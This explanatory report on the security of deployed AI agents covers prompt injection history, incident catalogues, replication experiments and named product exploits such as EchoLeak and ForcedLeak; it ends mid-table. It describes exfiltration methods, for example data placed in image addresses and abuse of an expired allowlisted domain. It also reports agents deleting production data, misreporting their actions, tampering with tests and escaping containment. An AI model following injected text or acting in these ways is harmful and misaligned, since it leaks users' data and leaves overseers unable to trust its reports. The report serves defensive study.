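# How security failures of deployed AI agents shape threat models and defences

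## What is an AI agent, and how was its security pictured before the incidents?

An AI agent is software that lets a language model carry out a task by choosing tools, using them and working out the next step from what comes back. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. A tool is any function that the surrounding program lets the model use, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a command line or a payment service. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before anything happens, but an agent can send the message or delete the file itself. Since 2025, researchers, companies and public bodies have published a growing record of agents that leaked data, damaged systems or carried out an attacker's wishes, which has changed what defenders guard against and what they build. A handful of people had already worked out much of the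 danger in 2022 and 2023, using simple text programs and mock-ups, before agents held many real permissions.

### The loop, and an email assistant

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls crowdsourcing 211 definitions on Twitter. He settled on defining an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

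An email assistant shows how the loop works. Suppose a user asks it to check whether Amy has replied about a contract and, if she has, to tell her that all is well. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request into one long text. The model reads this text and writes a request to search the mailbox for Amy's messages. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text. The model reads the whole text again, now with Amy's words in it, and writes a request to send a reply. The harness sends the reply and adds a note that it was sent. The model then writes a closing answer for the user without requesting another tool, so the loop stops.

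The model only writes text. The harness turns some of that text into actions on the mailbox, so a developer can block an action in the harness. But the model bases its next step on a single running text that includes everything the assistant has read during the task, whoever wrote it.

A useful assistant needs more than a search function. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a test assistant with roughly the tools listed below. Each tool permits the assistant to do something, and most also give attackers a way in.

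| Tool | What it permits | Whose text comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Seeing every message, including contracts and password resets | Anyone who knows the user's address |
| Address book | Seeing the user's contacts | Mostly the user |
| Send mail | Writing to anyone in the user's name | Nobody's; text goes out |
| Open a web address | Fetching a page, and passing data to its owner inside the address | Whoever wrote the page |
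| Notes kept between sessions | Storing facts and rereading them later | Anyone whose text the assistant saved |

Security researchers call anything the agent reads "untrusted content" if someone other than its user or developer could have written it. Most of what this assistant reads is untrusted content, and it cannot do its job without reading it.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that this makes defending an agent different from defending a bare model. A model without tools or memory takes one input and gives one output, so a defender can filter both, although the early experiments below suggest that such filters are less effective than this implies. With an agent, a series of actions can cause harm even if the user authorised each one, and hostile text can stay in the agent's stored notes for weeks before it has any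 effect.

### A threat model for the assistant

A threat model states what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, and by which routes harm could come. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes data-centric threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence for selected data. A threat model for the email assistant might read as follows.

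The first asset is the content of the mailbox. Another is the user's name, since messages from the assistant look like they come from the user. The mailbox can also give access to other accounts, because many services send password resets there. Finally, the user does not want to lose the mail.

The most likely attacker is a stranger who knows the address and needs no other access. Other possible attackers are someone who writes a web page that the assistant opens, someone who has taken over a friend's account, and a colleague with a grudge. A threat does not need an attacker. NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system. That definition covers an assistant misreading a request and emptying the wrong folder, a danger that the early writers on prompt injection mostly left aside.

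Hostile text can reach an email assistant through messages, attachments and web pages. Private data can leave in a message the assistant sends, a web address it opens, or a link that it shows and the user clicks. In a remark reproduced on the website Ftrain, Willison later coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's instructions, and some way of sending data out. An email assistant has all three by design. Removing any one would block this kind of theft, although a hostile message could still get the assistant to delete things.

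The last part is the trust boundaries, where text or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. An ordinary mail program has a fairly clear boundary, because it displays a stranger's message without acting on instructions in it. The assistant's boundary should run between the user's request and the text of the messages, but the loop puts both into one text. A company could draw a second boundary between internal and external senders. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for details of a planned share sale, which may be a proper request from a colleague or an attack from an outsider. Labelling senders helps against the outsider but not against the colleague with the grudge, whose mail carries the trusted label.

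### Why the boundary does not hold

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text sits in content that the agent reads, such as an email. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the indirect case as one where the prompt is trusted because it comes from the system's designer, and the data is untrusted because it comes from outside. In the paper's example, a hiring tool summarises CVs, and a candidate has written an instruction to the tool into their CV.

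People who know web security tend to recognise this as SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software. Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. If a careless developer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to run it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, drew the parallel at once, because developers were building prompts the same way, by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text.

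Prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection, but the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. With parameterised queries, the developer sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as part of the command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but seven months later he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields for instruction and input, and injection still worked through the input field.

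David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database separates the commands it runs from the data it stores. A language model has only a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next one. Developers can mark some passages as data, and can train a model to give the developer's instructions more weight. Both make the model less likely to follow instructions planted in data, but neither guarantees that it won't, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that a database won't run data as a command.

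Another difference, which may be harder to overcome, is that an inbox is full of requests the user would like someone to deal with, whereas a username in a web form never needs to be a command. Chang and colleagues describe a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. The line is content to report if the user has asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to do what the document requires. So even a model that kept perfect track of who wrote what would still have to judge which of other people's requests its user wants it to act on.

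For these reasons David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with low privileges induces to use its high privileges on their behalf. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and says designers should assume that an attacker who can get text in front of a model could use its tools directly. He says there is "a good chance" that the flaw will never be fully fixed, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. He still draws a lesson from the history of SQL injection. People described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

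### What people knew in 2022 and 2023

The first known report of prompt injection was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the small AI safety firm wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble published the exchange on 22 September, when the flaw was already in the news. In a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Preamble's Jon Cefalu said that people had already used the attack in the wild.

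The problem was in the news because Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter that month in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate. Willison wrote them up on 12 September and proposed the name "prompt injection", which another Twitter user had tried out in May. Three days later a recruitment startup released a bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and users quickly got it to repeat nonsense and threaten the president. The next day, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

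In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often an attacker could make an application print a chosen sentence or reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Perez and Ribeiro attacked 35 prompts from OpenAI's own page of examples with short handwritten texts. The application printed the chosen sentence in up to 58.6% of attempts when it was hostile and 70% when it was harmless, and it revealed the hidden instructions in up to 23.6%. The 58.6% came from the newest of the five GPT-3 models they compared. The weakest printed the hostile sentence in only 13.8% of attempts, so a better model was no safer at that point.

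All of this was direct injection against programs that could only write text, and in most cases only the attacker saw the result. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, conceded that the flaw hardly matters in such programs, but said it becomes dangerous when a program can use tools. His example was Justin Alvey's working prototype of a voice assistant that searched its owner's mail and sent replies. Willison asked what it would do if an incoming message told it to forward the most interesting recent mail to a stranger and then delete the evidence, though he did not run that attack. He recommended that assistants show a message to the user before sending it, and warned that if a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker can still look for the other 5%.

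Greshake and colleagues had by then named indirect injection and made the first systematic study of it. In their mock email program, a GPT-4 assistant read a poisoned message and forwarded it to everyone in the address book, as a computer worm would. In another test, the assistant saved part of the hostile text in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to reread the last conversation, when it followed the hostile text again. They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in a web page on their own computer. The chatbot then tried to coax the user into revealing their real name so that it could pass the name to the attacker. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed the kind of text it was meant to block, but not when similar text arrived inside a page.

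From this they predicted attacks on assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send it out with no human involved. They also expected messages that spread themselves and problems that pass from one agent to another. Their evidence showed that such attacks were possible but gave little indication of how likely they were. The mock tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. The group had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant most like their email program. Other researchers confirmed the prediction on that product only in 2025, with an attack they called EchoLeak. Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, though they remarked that their texts often worked at the first attempt. Against GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, the attack was much less effective inside larger programs. Nobody in 2023 knew whether criminals would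 try such attacks or how much harm a successful one would do, since few assistants yet held anything worth stealing.

### Four kinds of event

Claims about agent security often run together four things that carry very different weight as evidence.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. The email assistant has one if it cannot distinguish a stranger's text from its user's request, even when nobody is attacking it. Many vulnerabilities in released software receive a public identifier, called a CVE, but a CVE is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

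In a demonstrated attack, researchers exploit the weakness in a shipped product, without real victims, and report it. The Bing Chat test meets this definition. The worm comes close, but it was tested in a mock email program that was not a shipped product.

Here, an incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, such as the assistant forwarding a real person's mail to a thief. Official definitions are narrower. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential danger. According to the text reprinted by beSpacific, the harms that qualify are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The stolen mail would probably qualify as a violation of rights. The hijacking of the remote-work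 bot in 2022 would be harder to classify as one of these harms, but the AI Incident Database lists it as an incident in *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022). Counts of incidents can therefore differ considerably depending on the definition used.

A near miss is an event that would have done harm if something had not stopped it, such as when a user notices a strange recipient on a draft message and cancels it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system, and also discusses near-miss reporting as a design choice. This choice matters for agents because a near miss has no victim to complain, so outsiders will hear of the cancelled draft only if the user or the operator tells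 them.

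## What has gone wrong in public, and how often?

Researchers have mostly shown that attackers can hijack AI agents, but much of the harm real users have reported came from agents making mistakes when nobody was attacking them. The clearest evidence for this is a catalogue in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026). Nobody has published the figures needed to work out how often agents fail.

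### A catalogue of 199 cases

The group, at Texas A&M University, used AI agents to search the web for reports that first appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. A report qualified if an agent had acted through a tool and the action had caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Demonstrations counted only if they were on shipped products rather than research prototypes, so Greshake and colleagues' 2023 attack on a mock email program would not have qualified.

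The searches produced 253 reports. Another agent then compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account or a CVE entry. This confirmed 244 reports, though 76 of those needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven stayed unconfirmed and two contradicted their sources. One of these was a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

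Wang and colleagues then excluded 45 more cases, leaving 199. In some of the excluded cases, the vendor's own systems had failed or a malicious owner had wanted the harm. Reproducing others would have required training a model. Wang and colleagues call all 199 "incidents", but "cases" is a safer word because many are demonstrated attacks with no victim.

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 cases. Another 30 happened in AI companies' test environments, and 28 involved the supply of add-ons and tool servers. Workplace agents and browser agents account for 17 each, and personal assistants for 15. The remaining 25 involved payments and trading, groups of agents, customer service or cloud operations. Coding agents may have the most cases partly because they can often do damage through a command line, and partly because programmers are used to filing public bug reports.

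Each case also has a root cause, which is the one closest to the agent's decision if a report names several.

| Root cause | Why the agent's action did harm | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | It followed text in a web page, an email or other untrusted content | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a drastic step without the confirmation or limit a human process would require | 27 |
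| Goal overreach | It left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped the environment meant to contain it | 27 |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | A tool or package was malicious, or changed after the user approved it | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 |
| Fabrication | It stated false facts that someone relied on | 6 |
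| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error did the damage | 2 |
| Manipulation | Someone talked it into the action | 1 |

The cause behind prompt injection, in the first row, accounts for 41%, three times as much as the next cause. A reader who saw only these totals would conclude that hostile text is the main thing to guard against.

### Demonstrated attacks and harm in the wild

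The same cases also differ in their evidence. In 72 of them, real users or organisations suffered harm. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 come from AI companies' evaluations of their own agents, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports.

Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 cases of harm in the wild, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The most common harm in the wild was data loss, in 32 cases, usually after the agent acted on the wrong target or took a drastic step that nothing checked. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

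The labels behind these numbers seem reasonably sound. Two language models labelled each case, and a third settled their disagreements. The third model then relabelled all 72 cases without seeing the first answers, and in 66 of them it agreed with the original label on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six of the other cases had involved an attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have had none.

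The choice of what to include matters more. If all ten attack campaigns had real victims, the share without an attacker would fall from 62 of 72 to 62 of 82. A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), differs further. It lists 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. They find the same gap between demonstrations and harm, with real harm in only 5 of 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, compared with 179 of 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker.

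But attackers account for a much larger share of the harm in Kumar and colleagues' registry. Among generative AI systems where the agent itself acted, 81 records involve real harm, of which 34 are failures without an attacker and 44 are attacks in the wild. The share is larger probably because Kumar and colleagues include misuse, where someone deliberately sets an agent to do harm, while Wang and colleagues leave out malicious owners. Both catalogues support the conclusion that demonstrations are a poor guide to what has hurt people so far. The claim that most harm has no attacker holds for agents working for well-meaning owners, but may not hold for agents in general.

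It is also unclear why so few of the recorded cases of real harm involve prompt injection, which is easy to demonstrate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which attackers preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers because these are cheaper and more reliable. If that is the reason, attackers might turn to agents once that becomes the easier way in. Another possibility is that victims don't notice. The owner of a deleted database usually finds out quickly, but someone whose assistant has copied private mail to a stranger may never find out. The two known cases are therefore a minimum, and the true number is unknown.

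### Testing a report beside a matched control

Reports of agent failures usually include a claim about the cause. In the Replit case, the reported cause of the deletion was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. A careless model or a misunderstood task could also have led to the deletion, and each cause would need a different fix.

Wang and colleagues test such claims with their ROGUE-AI framework. They rebuild the situation offline with invented data and make a matched control, a second copy that lacks only the suspected cause. They then run agents on both copies and compare how often harm occurs.

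They break each claim into a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. In the Replit rebuild, the task is to fix a bug in a demonstration application, and the environment is a code repository under a code freeze. The hazard is that the application's tests use the production database. The action is running those tests, as a programmer normally would to check a fix, and the harm is that this wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so an agent can run them safely.

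For a given model, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm | do(hazard)) − P(harm | do(no hazard))

The "do" means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, rather than just observing agents that happened to meet it, whose situations might also differ in other ways.

The comparison is valid only if the two copies are otherwise identical, so code compares their files, tools and prompts. A script that acts as recklessly as possible must be able to cause the harm in the rebuilt incident but not in the control. A model from a different vendor than the builder's also checks that ordinary work on the task would lead to the hazard, and that the builder has not added pressure or prohibitions missing from the report. After each session, code inspects the files, database rows or sent mail to determine whether harm occurred. It ignores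 the agent's account, because agents sometimes misreport what they did, as Replit's agent did.

One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions without it (0.2%). The estimated effect of the hazard is therefore 17.7 percentage points. Without the controls, it would be unclear whether the model might have caused harm in some of those 64 sessions even if the hazard had been absent.

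Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it could be tested on, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same rebuilds.

These averages combine situations with very different risks, so an average of 18% does not mean that every situation carries roughly that risk. All five models caused harm in 18 of the 108 rebuilds, and none caused harm in 51. In the Replit rebuild, models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 repeated runs.

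Of the 108 replications, 89% reproduced the reported harm, meaning that at least one model caused it in at least one session with the hazard. In the main runs, the five models reproduced 57 of the 108, or 53%. The researchers then gave the other 51 to older and weaker models, which reproduced 23 without any change. They reproduced another 16 by adjusting the rebuilds within what the reports allowed, for instance by giving the agent more turns. Most of the reported mistakes are therefore possible for some model, including some mistakes that newer models no longer make. The 12 reports that never reproduced may still be accurate, since most of them leave out what led up to the harmful step.

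A successful replication also does not prove what happened at the company. The researchers had no access to its logs and often did not know which model it had used. They filled gaps in the reports with neutral defaults, and other builders may choose different ones. When another model rebuilt 11 cases without seeing the originals, the overall rate of harm was similar, at 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33. But the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The pooled rates are therefore more reliable than the result for any single case.

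Some controls were also flawed. In seven of the successful replications, no control differed from the incident only in the hazard, so part of the measured effect may come from something else. Nearly all the tests ran in simulations with one simple agent program. For ten cases of destructive actions, the group also tested two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, close to the 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in the simple program. This is reassuring about the simulated results for coding agents, but the group did not test browser or email agents in real products. The group also used the replications to study why agents took the harmful step and which defences prevented it.

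### Other counts

Published totals range from a few dozen to nearly 20,000, mainly because they count different things.

The largest count comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which covers all kinds of AI and listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD does not independently verify the stories. A hazard need not involve any particular failure. One entry covers the investor Jaan Tallinn's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Another, *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), classifies as a hazard the news that most widely used agents lack formal risk assessments, while noting that nobody had reported direct harm. The total is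 useful for following press coverage, but it does not show how many agents have done damage.

The AI Incident Database also covers all AI. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Cyera, a vendor of data-security products, published a count closer to the subject in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev used a language model and then manual review to narrow 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 down to 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system had harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. This supports the view that accidents are common, but Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem and the figures are hard to check. The categories in the post add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 344 nor 188, and they include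 robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 GitHub issues that users had filed about AI coding tools. It confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. In one case, a user asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset and six months later received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. The study looked for harm during ordinary use, so the absence of attackers in its results is not evidence of how common attacks are. It does suggest that the news misses many failures, since GitHub issues about coding tools alone yielded more than Wang and colleagues found across the whole web.

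METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, chose 18 of these as the most interesting from its own tests, where it had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating.

| Count | What it covers | Total | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Agent cases, including demonstrations | 199 | 90 |
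| Kumar and colleagues | Agent-related records, including demonstrations | 487 | 92 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Damage relevant to businesses | 344 | 188 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Safety failures in coding tools | 547 | All, by design |
| METR | Agents acting against their users' intentions | 44 | Not given |
| OECD | News of harm or danger from any AI | About 19,660 | Not given |

The totals cannot be added together because the same event can appear in several of them. For example, Halamish and Tokarev drew on both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's data.

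### Why none of these is a rate

What the catalogues contain depends heavily on who publishes. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main analysis, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Without that site, the share of records with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. Openness can also make a company look worse. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. People seldom report attacks that a defence stopped, so the catalogues cannot show how well defences work in practice.

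The labels also involve judgment. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable because it was unclear whether the agent itself had acted. The share of agent actions with real harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how they assign the debatable records.

The most basic problem with these catalogues is that none records how many agents were in use or, better, how many tasks they carried out, so we can't calculate a failure rate. This makes the recent growth hard to interpret. The cases that Wang and colleagues collected rose from 63 in the whole of 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Those with an attacker went from 50 to 59, and those without from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, but cases could also have risen while each agent became safer, if people used many more agents or gave them harder work. Companies may also have started to disclose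 more. Of the 90 cases without an attacker across both periods, 28 were not harm in the wild, and nearly all of those came from AI companies' own evaluations.

The OECD's incident monitor compares reported AI incidents with the volume of AI news. In *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor's data, the number of reported incidents grew, but their share of AI-related news events stayed stable. The monitor's own page now describes a falling share. Either trend could come from changes in what newspapers choose to write about.

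The 18% to 33% from the ROGUE-AI tests is a true rate, but it applies only to agents that the researchers had already placed in front of a hazard. Real-world risk also depends on how often agents encounter a hazard. If they did so in one task in a thousand, those rates would mean harm in roughly two or three tasks in ten thousand, and at one task in a hundred thousand, harm would be a hundred times rarer. The public record does not show which frequency is closer to the truth.

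## How did prompt injection become a documented flaw in real products?

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues could test their poisoned email only on a mock assistant. By 2025, real assistants could read company mail, code and customer records, and researchers had begun to demonstrate the same kind of data theft on them. Vendors fixed the products and sometimes issued CVEs, the public records used for other software flaws. The attacks on products described here are demonstrations, not known thefts. They changed threat models because each one disproved an assumption that developers had relied on to keep data safe.

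### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Only employees can use their company's Copilot, but outsiders can put text where it searches by emailing an employee.

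Ravia's team at the startup Aim Security found that sending an employee a single email could be enough to steal data, even if the employee never opened it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the email along with genuine company material. The model then followed the email's instructions, chose something sensitive from the retrieved text, and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the browser sent the data out as soon as it displayed the answer.

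Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click". Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which suggests that the employee did not have to do anything. In Ravia's more detailed account, the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, although the team achieved this with questions on various topics. The attacker was also limited to what was in the model's context, such as the conversation and the documents it had just retrieved, and could not get the whole mailbox at once.

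Microsoft had several defences, and all of them failed. A filter was meant to catch injected instructions, but an email containing instructions for its recipient looks much like ordinary business mail. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but missed links written in some forms. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft services that could pass data to outsiders. Copilot normally names the messages it has used, but instructions in the email could stop it from doing so.

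Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair, partly because the problem was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

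Microsoft labelled the flaw CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft also told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. Microsoft runs the service, so it is better placed than anyone else to check, but it didn't explain in its statement how it had checked.

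It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's own FAQ, *EchoLeak*, mentions that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped this attack, but it would also have prevented Copilot from helping with most outside correspondence.

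People also disagreed about how new EchoLeak was. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia had already addressed this kind of objection, arguing that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document, or could steal only a narrow range of data. Both can be right, because EchoLeak used an old mechanism but needed much less help from the victim.

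Ravia proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outsider's text gets a model to use internal data without the user's consent. He compared this to stack overflows, memory errors that engineers learned to block with a specific guard once they had distinguished them from related errors. Aim sold a guard against scope violations, so it had a commercial interest in promoting the term. The idea is still useful because it gives defenders something more definite to look for than "malicious text", which can look innocent.

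### Assumptions that other products disproved

Chang and colleagues describe an attack on agents connected to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. The agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents connect to tools published by others. An attacker files what looks like a normal bug report in a public repository, and the user asks the agent to deal with it. The agent copies information from the user's private repositories into a proposed code change in the public one. Anyone can read it there, so the attacker does not need a hidden channel to their own server, which EchoLeak relied on.

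Reading a bug report, looking at private code and proposing a change are all ordinary steps in this kind of work. The harm comes only when private data ends up in a public place.

Salesforce's Agentforce, whose agents work with customer records, was designed to block data transfers to arbitrary web domains. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) describes how the security company Noma defeated this protection. The hostile text came in through a web form for potential customers and took effect when an employee used an agent to process the enquiries. One of the domains on Agentforce's approved list had expired, so an attacker could buy it. ForcedLeak showed that text in a company's own database may still come from a stranger, and that a list of approved domains stays safe only if someone maintains it.

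ShareLeak, from 2026, affected agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Capsule Security showed that text entered into a SharePoint form could get such an agent to email customer data to an attacker. Microsoft accepted this as a flaw in its platform, patched it, and issued CVE-2026-21520, although one could argue that a company creates the danger itself when it connects an agent to both a form and an email account.

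In all these attacks, the model mistakes someone's text for an instruction. Many defences therefore try to keep instructions separate from data. In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that this separation is not enough. The text an agent reads also contains facts supplied by its tools, such as who wrote a comment. An attacker's text could make a model misread where these facts end and the comment begins, so that it attributes a stranger's comment to the project's maintainer. The agent still does the task it was given, but relies on false information.

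Against agents with the best available defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while false data succeeded in 50% in the worst case. The false-data attack requires the attacker to know how the agent lays out its data. The gap suggests that a defence can nearly eliminate one kind of injection and still leave agents vulnerable to a closely related kind. The group also demonstrated the attack on real products. Browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked on things the attacker had chosen, and coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, ran the attacker's commands. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

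*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports another finding from the same month, by the company Manifold Security, that other browser extensions could start built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, such as reading the user's Gmail. The assistant waited for a click but didn't check that a person had made it. This attack is harder to deliver than one sent by email, because the victim must have installed a hostile extension. The flaw is also easier to fix, because it was in ordinary code and not in the model's judgment. Still, it shows that a threat model can't assume that a request really comes from the user just because it appears to.

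### How the attacks differ

"Prompt injection" covers all of these except the forged click, and the shared term makes it easy to assume that one defence could stop them all. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft's security response centre, published a taxonomy meant to correct that assumption. It describes an attack by nine properties, each with two possible values. They chose only properties that affect which defences work, and they classify each attack together with the user's task and the system.

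They apply it to six published attacks, four of which appear below. In the Copilot memory attack, an ordinary-looking document gets the assistant to save a malicious rule after the user answers a harmless question. The attack on Devin, a coding agent, splits its instructions between two web pages. In the skill attack, someone tampers with a skill, a set of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task.

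| Property | GitHub | Copilot memory | Devin | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is the attack in one piece or several? | One | One | Several | One |
| Can the user see the text? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could a person understand it without decoding? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it wait for a condition? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does it aim to change the agent for later tasks? | No | Yes | No | No |
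| Is it related to the user's topic? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it aim to change the agent's actions, or only their content? | Actions | Content | Actions | Actions |
| Does it leave the user's task intact? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These differences affect which defences work. A defence that limits what untrusted text can influence might stop the GitHub attack but could miss the later effects of the memory attack, because the saved rule may reappear in another conversation as text the agent trusts. A filter that examines each page separately may find nothing wrong with either page shown to Devin. Checking that the user got the right result wouldn't reveal the GitHub or memory attacks, since both are meant to let the agent complete the user's task.

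EchoLeak, which is not among the six, would probably count as changing only content under these definitions, because the taxonomy treats the final answer as an action and Copilot was going to answer the employee anyway. A monitor that looked for unexpected tool calls might therefore have flagged nothing while the browser sent out the data.

### What the thefts have in common

For all their differences, the main data thefts fit Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

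| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Company mail, files and chats | An email from outside | The address of an image |
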